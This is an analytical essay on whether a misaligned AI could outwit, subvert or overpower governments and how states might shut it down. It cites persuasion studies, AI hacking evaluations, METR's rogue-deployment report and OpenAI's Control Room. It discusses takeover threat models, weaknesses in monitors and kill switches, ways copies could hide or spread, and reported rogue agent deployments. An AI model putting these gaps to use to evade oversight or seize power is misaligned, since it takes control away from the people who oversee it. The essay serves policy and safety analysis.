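To outwit a government, a system must know or foresee things that officials do not, and hide its plans from them. Models already behave differently when they detect signs of a test, so they clearly have some ability to hide. The best evidence that an AI could know more than a state about the state's own defences comes from cryptography, which keeps messages secret and lets a computer check who sent an order or a payment.

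On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies reported them to the US government and are withholding their methods. The new findings concern cryptography in use. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher, but neither attack affected any system in use.

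Three days before the statement, the US National Security Agency had told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers and uses different mathematics that does not share the weaknesses. In its announcement, reprinted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the agency called the discoveries and quantum computing together a "significant threat" and warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that officials see no immediate threat, but that researchers expect the attacks to improve.

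A year earlier, three researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had explained why AI might find such things in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025). They wrote that a team of half a dozen experts might spend a million dollars to produce one promising idea for breaking a code, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. When it is cheap to check whether an idea works, a search can be worthwhile even if almost every attempt fails. The advantage then goes to whoever has the most computing power, and a superintelligence with access to large data centres would have plenty.

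The episode shows that AI can help find flaws in something every modern state relies on before the state knows about them. It doesn't show that an AI could use that knowledge to defeat a state. People ran these tests, recognised what they had found and warned the government. A misaligned system might have kept the discovery to itself, but two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that such a secret might not last long. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new methods in the first half of 2027. Until a government has done the same, some of its communications may be vulnerable.

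Reading an enemy's secrets has also been less decisive than one might expect. During the Second World War, Britain and the United States read many of Germany's most secret messages for years without Germany realising it, but they still had to defeat the German army. Better knowledge makes every other method more effective, but a government that loses its secrets can still give orders, and its soldiers and officials can still carry them out.

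Governments also have some protection against an opponent that plans better than they do. Events depend on accidents and the choices of millions of people, and no planner can foresee all of them. Officials can limit what an AI knows about their plans by discussing them in person. A superintelligence would still make fewer mistakes, and it could wait for a good moment, which few human conspirators can do.

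### Subverting a government

To subvert a government, a system needs help from government employees or access to the computers they use. It could try to persuade, pay or deceive the employees.

In experiments that ended in May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 AI models could change the opinions of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with one of the models, which was instructed to change their minds, and rated the statement again. The average setup moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. In one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

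The models persuaded people mainly by supplying a lot of information. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. In the most persuasive setups, about 30% of the factual claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. Training a model with ten times as much computation added only about 1.6 points, so if that trend held, a millionfold increase would add less than ten. A superintelligence might not follow the trend, but the results don't suggest that people become defenceless as models grow.

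*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes later experiments that compared AI with human experts, again in text conversations about British policy. The researchers recruited elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. None of the 275 people in the comparison with debaters and laypeople outperformed it. The advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, which suggests that the advantage came from the volume of claims. The people being persuaded could barely tell when claims were false.

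However, when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If a system held one such conversation with a tenth of a country's voters, average opinion across the electorate would initially shift by about 1.3 points. That might decide a close referendum held the next day, but several months later the shift would be only about 0.2 points. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect. But the participants were paid to talk for a median of 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that this kind of attention is hard to get outside a survey.

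A system might need to persuade only a few officials rather than a tenth of the voters. If it advised a minister every day, it would have hours of the minister's attention and perhaps a good deal of trust, and neither experiment tested a relationship like that. But agreeing with a policy in a survey carries no risk, while an official who ignores a court order may go to prison. The closest thing to a real sacrifice in the 2026 experiments was giving some of a £1 bonus to charity. People gave 15 pence more after talking to AI than after talking to professional fundraisers, but four and a half months later there was no detectable effect on a new donation.

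A superintelligence could use money and promises to win over people it could not persuade by argument. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could threaten or deceive people, or honestly promise to treat their helpers well after winning. Helpers could then rent servers and buy property in their own names, so the authorities would see only ordinary businesses. Rendall and colleagues present Lukas Gloor's more ambitious idea that a system could offer its own code to a foreign government with little to lose and promise to help it gain world domination.

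Recruiting people would be risky for a superintelligence because any of them might report it. If it approached 50 officials and each had a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that none of them would is about 8%. It could reduce the risk by never telling them whom they were working for, as intelligence services do. But people who think they are doing an ordinary job are less likely to follow obviously illegal orders.

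Hacking would let a system do without some of these people. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence, separating the ability to find a flaw in software from the ability to exploit a known one. On an index built from about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months).

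The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. However, Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw.

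A government's network is harder to break into than a single program. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, reports a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. Epoch AI reports that Mythos completed one simulated network from start to finish in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed each time. But the institute could not determine whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems, according to the journalist Quinn. Models have improved since then. By September, OpenAI had classed its Astra model's hacking ability as "critical" and planned to limit its strongest capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

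CEPA's *The Myths of Mythos* objects that such models mainly make hacking cheaper, and that the leading intelligence agencies have probably had similar abilities for years. Those agencies have broken into one another's governments many times, stealing secrets and sometimes causing damage, but no major power has lost its sovereignty that way. Fear of retaliation and a shortage of skilled staff held them back. A superintelligence would have no shortage of staff and might fear retaliation less. But to rule through a government's computers, it would have to stay in them, and officials who discovered the intrusion could disconnect the computers and work by telephone and on paper for a while.

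### Overpowering a government

To overpower a government, a system has to stop soldiers and police officers from carrying out their orders. It could do so with weapons, or by disabling the electricity, fuel and communications they need.

An AI without factories might take over machines that people have built. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, projects that the world's robots, including drones and self-driving vehicles, will far outnumber the US government's civilian and military workforce. If many robots share a security flaw, a hostile state or a misaligned AI could take control of millions of them at once through a software update. In one of the paper's scenarios, hijacked machines cripple the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, which handle about a third of US container shipping capacity.

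Comparing the number of robots with the number of federal employees exaggerates the danger, because most of these robots could not hold a street against the police. Vermeer and colleagues themselves worry most about machines that combine mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing power to run a very capable AI. They recommend that manufacturers build specialised robots where possible, and that governments set security standards and ban the riskiest combinations of abilities. Such rules would help most if adopted before the robots are in use. The number of robots that a hostile AI could hijack still depends largely on decisions that manufacturers and governments have yet to make.

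There is little evidence on new weapons. As of November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine US military superiority, though they note that another country would try to keep one secret. They also warn that a rogue AI might be impossible to deter. Deterrence works when an opponent has something to lose and the defender knows where to strike. A threat to destroy one copy of an AI means little if others survive, and copies might be running in a friendly country's hospitals.

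*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times to rehearse how a government might respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council and had to advise the president during the attack. The exercise can show how people make decisions under pressure, but it assumes that the agents can mount such an attack.

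RAND researchers have also studied how an AI might go further and wipe out humanity. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that it would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control of key physical systems such as nuclear launch systems, the ability to hide its actions for long enough and persuade people to help it, and the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it. None of the scenarios in the study could happen by accident, and each would be extremely difficult to carry out.

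To overrule a government, an AI needs a goal that leads it to threaten people who get in its way, but it doesn't need to want anyone dead. It can let people go on running the power stations, as conquerors generally have. It also needs to be integrated with important systems or able to get into them, and it needs to hide or win people over. Of these requirements, governments have the most influence over integration, because they decide which of their systems an AI may control.

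### Intelligence and power

A common objection is that intelligence alone does not give anyone power. The cleverest people in a country seldom run it, and a brilliant prisoner stays in prison. Presidents and generals have power because people obey them out of habit, legal duty, loyalty or fear, and at first no one would have any of these reasons to obey an AI.

The usual reply is that humans control gorillas, which are stronger, because humans are more intelligent. But a single clever human dropped into the jungle would not control anything. Humans gained their power over thousands of years by sharing knowledge and building tools and institutions. A superintelligence would start with most of that knowledge, and its many copies could form an institution of their own. It would still need time to win people's obedience, or enough machines to do without it. The objection is strongest against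 scenarios in which an AI takes over within hours of its creation, and much weaker against those in which companies and ministries have relied on it for years.

Other sceptics accept that an AI could be superintelligent but point out that its plans would still need experiments, factories and time. If a new weapon normally takes four years to design and six to test and produce, an AI that designs it in a day still needs six years. Calculation can replace some experiments. Generous and colleagues estimate that, at the earlier rate of progress, scientists would have taken until the 2070s to predict the shapes of proteins as accurately as the AI system AlphaFold does. But AlphaFold learned from structures that scientists had determined in laboratories over decades, and no comparable test data exist for weapons that haven't been invented. Production delays matter less if the system relies on software,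 which it can copy in minutes, or on weapons the state already has.

A state also has territory, armed forces and in some cases nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues describe the worry that a superintelligence could locate an opponent's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a perfect missile defence. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could defeat such attempts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Simple arithmetic supports his view. If a state has twelve submarines at sea and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, the chance of finding all twelve is 28%, and a single surviving submarine can destroy several cities.

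Rendall and colleagues reply that people speculating about what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a good reason not to feel certain that the deterrent would hold, but if people can't judge what a superintelligence could do, they can't be confident that it would win either. A more specific reason to doubt the deterrent is that nuclear weapons are made to threaten other states, and are of little use against an AI that runs on a state's own territory or has won over the officers who would have to launch them.

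The AI also depends on electricity, chips and the people who maintain them. If a tenth of its chips failed each year and it could not replace them, it would lose half of them within seven years. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where the factories rely on thousands of specialists and suppliers elsewhere. An AI that broke with humanity before robots could do this work would run short of hardware, which gives governments a strong bargaining position until then. However, an AI can keep paying people to maintain its machines, and most of them would have no reason to think they were helping to overrule anybody. A government that relies on the AI to balance the power grid will also hesitate to cut off its electricity.

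Governments will also have capable AIs of their own. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter in August 2026 that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks on targets such as hospitals and water plants. In the same letter, the companies argued that AI is already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Defenders also have some advantages over attackers. They can search their own code before they release it, they can act openly, and a developer can give them a new model before anyone else has it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

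*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about protecting critical infrastructure against a future superintelligence. The essay points out that the same protection would also work against a superintelligence that obeyed a rogue state or a power-hungry company, so a government would not have to know in advance who its enemy was. But defenders have to repair thousands of systems, some decades old, and a single one they miss may be all an attacker needs.

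Karnofsky argues that a balance of power among AIs fails if they side with one another against people. A government need not assume that they will, but it needs to know where its defensive AI comes from. If the strongest model in the world is misaligned and the government uses copies of it to guard its networks, those copies may share the aims of the AI attacking them. An older model that the government trusts more may be too weak to stop the attack. Using a mixture of systems from different developers, with people checking their work, offers some protection against both problems. This works best when the strongest model is only slightly ahead of the next, which is also when nobody has a decisive strategic advantage.

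### A small state and a nuclear power

How these considerations balance depends heavily on the state. The government of a country of two million people might keep its tax records, hospital files and identity register on foreign companies' servers, and the country might have no large data centre of its own. A superintelligence abroad could then know more about the country's finances than its finance ministry does. It would need to win over only a few dozen people to influence most important decisions, and the country's few security specialists might never notice.

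The system might overpower such a state without weapons. If parliament banned it from the country, it could shut down the foreign servers the country relies on. A parliament that repealed the ban after a week of closed hospitals would have given in to pressure, as small states have often given in to creditors and larger neighbours. It would still be sovereign if it could have kept the ban and endured the consequences. The system overrules the state only if it goes on operating in the country whatever officials do, and for that it needs either officials who disobey the state or some force on the ground. The country could make this harder by keeping paper records and a spare copy of its registers at home, and by asking its allies for help, but it could not reach the data centres abroad.

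A nuclear-armed state that hosts the data centres could send its own police to shut them down, without needing missiles. Its arsenal discourages other countries from forcing it to keep the AI running, and its intelligence agencies, engineers and powerful AIs can look for intruders. An AI that fought such a state openly would risk most of its own computing power. On present evidence, it would probably lose unless it had first gained a large lead in technology or control over much of the armed forces.

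Subversion is a more serious danger in the country that builds the most advanced AI, because that country is also likely to use it most. The system might already be writing the army's software, advising the central bank and generating a good part of the country's tax revenue. If the government ordered it shut down, some of the officials responsible would honestly believe the order was a mistake. Their behaviour also matters to small states, which would have to rely on the host government to act against data centres they cannot reach themselves.

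## Whether governments could switch it off

Officials who want to switch off an AI may be trying to stop one deployment, suppress a system that has already spread, or remove every copy in the world. Companies can already stop a single deployment. Nobody knows how to remove every copy, though a state can usually keep its sovereignty without doing so.

### Why a few surviving copies may not matter

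The 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example runs 625 copies of a model. While they all stay in that cluster, one order can stop them. Suppose instead that they have moved to 625 separate places, and the authorities have a 99% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. On average, about six copies would survive. The chance of finding all 625 is 0.99 to the power of 625, or about 0.2%. To have a 95% chance of removing every copy, the authorities would need to reduce their chance of missing each one to about 1 in 12,000.

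A second search might not help much, because the copies that survived the first would be the best hidden. If it found half of the remaining six, the other three would have had time to make more copies.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that each copy's chance of being found is independent of the others'. If all the copies are hidden in the same way, a method with a 99% chance of exposing that hiding place has a 99% chance of exposing every copy. If they are hidden in very different places, their chances of being found are closer to independent, which is worse for the authorities.

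Suppressing the system would be easier than removing every copy. As in an epidemic, the number of copies shrinks if each makes fewer than one new copy, on average, before somebody finds it. The copy in the earlier example made 24 others in the ten days that a company typically takes to notice an intruder, so defenders would have to find copies 24 times faster, unless the copies ran short of vulnerable machines first.

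Six survivors would have about 100 chips between them, 1% of what the system had before. They might still do the work of a large team of experts, but they would have to do it in hiding, while the government could turn the recovered data centres against them. Computer security offers a rough precedent. The Conficker worm began infecting Windows computers in 2008 and still turned up on hundreds of thousands of machines years after security companies had cut it off from whoever controlled it. It was a nuisance, and no government lost any authority to it. (A worm can't make plans, of course.)

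If a parliament ordered every copy destroyed and some survived, its order would have failed, but the surviving copies would be evading the government more than ruling it unless they could also block its other decisions. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* takes this idea furthest. It argues that even a superintelligence anyone could download would no longer be an existential risk if defenders could stop it whenever it tried to do harm, but nobody has such a defence yet.

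Six copies of a superintelligence could matter a great deal if they multiplied faster than the authorities found them, or if a foreign government gave them a data centre. They could also matter if they already had access to something like the controls of a power grid, which they could misuse without much computing power.

### Stopping an AI inside the company that runs it

The best evidence that early shutdown works comes from METR's first Frontier Risk Report (May 2026). METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with confidential information about how the companies use and monitor them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from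 an active company investigation, or kept it running once the company made shutdown a high priority.

METR found that the agents were much worse at stealth, strategy and anticipating an opponent than at engineering. The best models also had to reason in words to do hard tasks, so a monitor could read their plans. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Because a model has to do this kind of thinking where a monitor can see it, METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to beat. This protection would end if models no longer needed to think in words.

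METR itself expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and the Hugging Face attack came two months later. Nothing in the attack suggests the agents could have survived a determined shutdown. But METR's reassuring judgement depends on somebody already investigating, and OpenAI's staff recognised the agents' part in the attack only after the leading organisers had gone.

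Stopping the agents has since become faster than noticing them. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains how it works in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the models in training. When they find a serious problem, they send the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from its model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions for a short time, a delay OpenAI is trying to eliminate. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service is restored.

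Thirty-five seconds is short compared with the time an agent would need to escape. Transferring the weights took 13 minutes in the earlier example, and a full replication takes at least half an hour. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitor triggers the stop. Control Room also stops only jobs that request its permission, which a copy on a stolen server wouldn't do. According to 凤凰网, Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs but not the service that the public uses, which has separate emergency procedures. Designing a service to turn off at any fault would be much harder if hospitals depended on it.

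### Cutting power and connections at home

If the company can't or won't stop the system, its government can send people to cut the electricity to a data centre or disconnect its networks. Large data centres have batteries and generators, so officials would have to shut those down too, preferably with the staff's help. The shutdown would also interrupt the work of every other customer in the building. That disruption is serious, but a government can accept it for one building or even a region.

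Such local measures are enough if officials know where most of the system's computing power is and the governments of those places all act. While AI chips remain as concentrated as they are now, officials know where to start. Suppose a system runs 90% of its copies in large data centres, divided equally among three countries, and the other 10% on small installations elsewhere. If all three governments cut the power on the same day, 10% of the system remains. If one of them refuses, perhaps because it hopes to gain from the system, 40% remains, and the other two governments have no lawful way to reach most of it.

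Local measures are not enough when the system can pursue its aims from small, scattered installations or when a state shelters it. A government might then consider more drastic measures.

### Measures with worldwide reach

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three drastic measures against a rogue AI, which he assumes is spreading worldwide and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat to people and to the US government. He considers only what the United States might do alone, at short notice and with global reach. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres or dividing networks into isolated parts, and attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI, though he thinks all of these are probably critical to an overall strategy. He also leaves out bombing and microwave weapons because they would be hard to use on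 a global scale.

#### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in anything that conducts electricity. At its strongest, the pulse reaches 50,000 volts per metre, or 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, which may be enough to destroy small components attached to it. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, so the same antenna inside would receive about 50 volts. Many data centres have thick walls and few windows, and modern electronics often have some protection against static electricity. The power grid is more exposed because its wires are long.

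The pulse from each explosion exceeds 75% of its maximum strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, and a bigger warhead does not make it much stronger. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. They could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one, and nobody knows how long that takes.

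For this to be worth doing, four assumptions would have to hold:

- The pulses would do enough damage to the electronics the AI uses, which nobody can establish without setting off a warhead.
- The United States would have enough suitable warheads and the means to deliver them.
- The attack would hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight it. An AI with shielded robots or stored backups might recover first.
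- Other nuclear powers would not retaliate, although the attack would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war.

Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four conditions would hold, especially for a global attack. If officials know where the AI is running, they can cut the power there instead. They would need the most warheads when they don't know where it is running, which is also when a pulse might seem most useful.

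#### Shutting down the internet

Disconnecting the internet would stop copies of the AI from spreading and coordinating. The internet has no main switch, but Vermeer considers three ways to get a similar effect.

One way the United States could try to switch off a superintelligence is to interfere with internet routing. The internet consists of about 200,000 networks, which exchange information about the addresses they can reach. If the largest of them, the backbone providers, all withdrew this information at the same moment, nearly everything would become unreachable. The United States would have to control all or nearly all of these providers at once, and many are foreign companies. It would also have to act before automatic safeguards restored the routes, and this would work only if the AI couldn't build its own routes through smaller networks.

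Governments could also attack the domain name system, the directory that converts a website's name into a numerical address. At the top of the directory are 13 root servers, run by 12 organisations. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so this option is easier politically. But the root servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and many other computers store recent answers, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. Even after that, an AI could use numerical addresses directly. People need names because they can't remember the numbers, so this measure might well harm the people fighting the AI more than the AI itself.

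The third approach is to disable the internet's physical infrastructure. Networks exchange traffic at more than 1,500 internet exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most internet traffic, but private links and satellites would still carry some. Vermeer considers a complete physical shutdown impossible in any useful amount of time, because it would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and nearly every country would have to agree.

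Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to find and remove the copies without using the internet to coordinate, while payments, hospitals and water plants struggled to operate. This is a serious objection to a shutdown if a government must suppress the system for months, because each day adds to the damage and makes public support harder to keep.

#### Sending other AIs after it

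Vermeer's remaining option is to release AI tools against the rogue system. One kind, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto the machines running the rogue AI and use up their computing power on useless calculations. The vermin would need to be very good at hacking and able to modify themselves faster than the rogue AI could adapt. Ideally they would also have a switch that let people remove them afterwards, but the rogue AI might find and use it.

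The other kind, a "hunter/killer AI", would look for copies of the rogue system and delete them. It would need to match its target while remaining under human control, and Vermeer suspects that these requirements may conflict. If people restrict what the hunter may do, it may lose to an unrestricted opponent. The hunter has an important advantage because its makers could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI has to fight for each machine.

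That advantage would matter most if the rogue AI had little hardware when it escaped its developer and was only slightly more capable than the hunter. Against a superintelligence, the hunter would probably have to be close to superintelligent too, and people who could build and control such a hunter would have solved much of the original problem. Although AI tools are speculative, Vermeer still judges them relatively more likely to work than the other options. He suggests using them first, then restricting the internet to stop the remaining copies from spreading, and using nuclear explosions only as a last resort. The order matters because hunters need working networks to reach their targets, and an electromagnetic pulse might destroy the data centres they run in.

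Vermeer draws three conclusions. Existing technical tools may not work against an AI that has spread around the world, so researchers need to look for others. Quick local and national responses are more promising than one country's attempt to act everywhere, and countries could make them possible by planning together before a crisis. Because there may be no good remedy, preventing the crisis is imperative.

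His pessimism applies to an extreme case, in which the AI has already spread or is about to, and the United States gets no help from anyone. The paper therefore gives little reason to doubt that governments could stop a system by acting earlier or together. But it gives good reason to doubt that a government can safely delay in the belief that it could always turn off the internet.

### Recognising the enemy

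A government can't choose among these measures until it knows what it is fighting. This was the main difficulty in RAND's exercise on rogue AI agents. For the two-hour sessions, Smith and colleagues recruited current and former officials, including several who had held very senior posts, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

In the first half, participants learned that a massive cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, there were reports of similar attacks in other countries, and no one knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread worldwide and were seizing factories, and nobody knew their goals.

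The participants' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, it was an act of war, and the United States should move forces to prevent Chinese action around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, the United States would want a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, the two countries had to cooperate immediately to lock down networks. A government can hardly prepare for war with China and share its network defences with China in the same week, so a mistake about the attacker could ruin the response even if every technical measure worked.

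Delay is also risky because the AI could keep copying itself. If the number of copies doubled every day, five would become 640 in the week between the two halves of the exercise. The participants therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They proposed strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

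They then found that they lacked the means to do much of this. Nobody had a good list of what to unplug first, or knew what else would fail as a result. The government had little ability to shut down particular kinds of machine, many of them foreign-made, without the manufacturers' help. Some participants thought the off switches would have to be physical, since an intruder might disable software ones. In one session, participants pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and computer networks officials would have to use to coordinate all this.

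Participants also wanted experts who could quickly analyse a captured copy of the AI, but most people with those skills work for AI companies. They wanted a plan drawn up beforehand, a private channel to Beijing for this kind of emergency, and backup systems for finance, food and health care. They disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some wanted civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous, while others feared people would wreck equipment the country needed.

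Many participants said that it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI that had spread so far. This is weak evidence about who would win, because the scenario assumed the spread and participants had only two hours to think of a defence. The list of missing capabilities is more informative, because it came from people who had run parts of the government and most of what they asked for would be just as useful against a human enemy.

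### Proving that no copy is left

A government that deletes every copy it can find may still need to convince its own citizens, or another state, that none remain. Barnett raised this problem, and it is still unsolved. An inspector can watch an engineer erase a hard drive, but can't tell whether someone copied the drive the day before. Mathematical methods let someone prove that they have a file, but no similar method can prove that they don't, because the proof would have to cover every storage device in the world.

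A developer could reduce the problem by recording every movement of the weights, from the first day of training, in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. After the deletion, auditors could check that each copy listed in the log was gone. This would be fairly convincing if carelessness were the only worry, but it would not rule out that a thief or an AI had copied the weights without leaving an entry.

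It is also unclear what counts as a copy. A version saved shortly before the end of training could make up most of the difference in ability with a little more training. Developers also train smaller models on the output of larger ones, and some of these smaller models might inherit the aims that made the original dangerous. A government that deleted only exact copies of the final weights might leave both the earlier versions and the smaller models behind.

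A running copy is easier to detect than a stored one because it needs electricity and chips and usually has to communicate. A stored copy can sit on a disk in a drawer for years, but it does nothing until someone runs it. Monitoring the hardware that could run a superintelligence is therefore more practical for a government than looking for every disk. Monitoring becomes less effective as algorithms improve and a dangerous system needs fewer chips.

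Two rival states would find it harder to get rid of dangerous models. If each promises to delete its model but can't prove that it has, each may keep a copy solely for defence, in case the other is lying.

### How delay and dependence change the decision

A system can be hard to switch off because it has spread, because people depend on it, or both. Thousands of unauthorised copies that nobody relies on would be hard to find, but no one would object to their removal. If an AI managed a country's hospitals and power grid from three known buildings, the government could easily find it, but switching it off would cause serious harm. Over time, a successful system is likely to become both widespread and necessary.

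The longer a government waits to shut down an AI, the more evidence of danger it may need to justify doing so. Suppose an uncontrolled AI would cause 1,000 units of harm. Early on, shutting it down might cause 1 unit of harm and be almost certain to work, so the government should act if it sees even a 0.1% chance that the AI is dangerous. A few years later, a shutdown might cause 100 units of harm because so much depends on the AI, and have only a 50% chance of working because the AI has spread. The expected benefit would then be half of 1,000 multiplied by the chance of danger, which exceeds 100 only if that chance is above 20%. This threshold is 200 times as high as the earlier one, and an AI that has become better at hiding may give the government less evidence of danger.

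The numbers are invented, and a real cabinet would probably wait even longer, because voters would notice the closed hospitals and might never learn what the shutdown had prevented. But a government can change two of these numbers in advance. If hospitals could manage without the AI for some weeks, a shutdown might do 10 units of harm instead of 100. If officials and companies had rehearsed the shutdown, it might have an 80% chance of success. The government could then justify acting on a 1.25% chance of danger. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare rapid and flexible containment measures before they need them.

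## How states could hand over authority without a fight

A government can lose its authority to an AI without ever trying to switch it off. It might hand over one decision after another, each for a good reason, and find years later that it can't take them back. In *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* (2026), an opinion piece for TIME, Will Marshall writes that the world is nearing a point where key decisions "could be transferred from humans to machines". The threat to a state depends mostly on whether it could reverse such a transfer.

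### Delegation and abdication

A state that hands a power to someone else has delegated it only if the state can still take it back. Otherwise it has abdicated the power, whatever the law says. The two look alike from day to day because in both cases someone other than the government makes the decisions.

A government has delegated a power, rather than abdicated it, if it could take the power back before serious harm occurs. To check, it can name the function it would have to resume, the deadline for resuming it, and the people and systems it would need, then determine whether it could assemble them in time.

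Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, set out a stricter test of this kind for civilian control over computing. Officials specify in advance the function, the deadline and how long the effect must last. Then they list failures that might happen together, such as a network outage while key staff are away. For each combination, at least one way of exercising the function must still work, and the AI systems must be unable to block or alter it. Testing for combined failures is sensible because a government is most likely to want a power back when several other things are going wrong.

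Central banks pass the simpler test in most countries. In Britain, a 1998 law lets the Treasury direct the Bank of England's monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances, with Parliament's approval needed within 28 days. A delay of a few weeks would be tolerable, because the Bank normally reviews interest rates only about every six weeks. Treasury economists could choose a rate, and the Bank's staff could carry out the decision. But a country that uses the euro would have to leave the currency and introduce a new one before it could set its own interest rates again, which would take months and might start a run on its banks in the first week.

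Pilots may have only seconds to take over from an autopilot. They have full authority to fly the plane and the controls are in front of them, so the outcome depends on whether they can still fly well. *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (Collins, 2026) summarises two older studies of this problem. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automating routine work leaves people to handle the exceptions with less practice than before. Endsley and Kiris found in 1995 that operators who are "out of the loop" have more trouble noticing errors and stepping in than people who do the task by hand.

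In 2009, the autopilot of an Air France jet disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the plane's speed sensors. The pilots took control at once and had time to recover, but they misunderstood what the plane was doing and kept it in a stall until it hit the sea less than five minutes later.

Suppose an AI decides 40,000 benefit claims every working day for a social security ministry. The ministry once had 4,000 caseworkers who each decided ten claims a day, but only 500 remain. If it switched the AI off, they could handle 5,000 claims a day, and after four weeks 700,000 people would be waiting. Many of them would have run out of money by then, and training new caseworkers takes six months. The minister could still lawfully switch the AI off, but the ministry has given up this power in practice, without anyone repealing a law. It might regain the power if it could pay every claimant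 last month's amount while it trained staff, provided that somebody other than the AI has last month's records.

Decisions on routine claims are relatively easy to check, because officials know what a correct one looks like. If the AI also wrote the ministry's rules, there might be nobody left who knew the reasons for them or what alternatives the ministry had considered.

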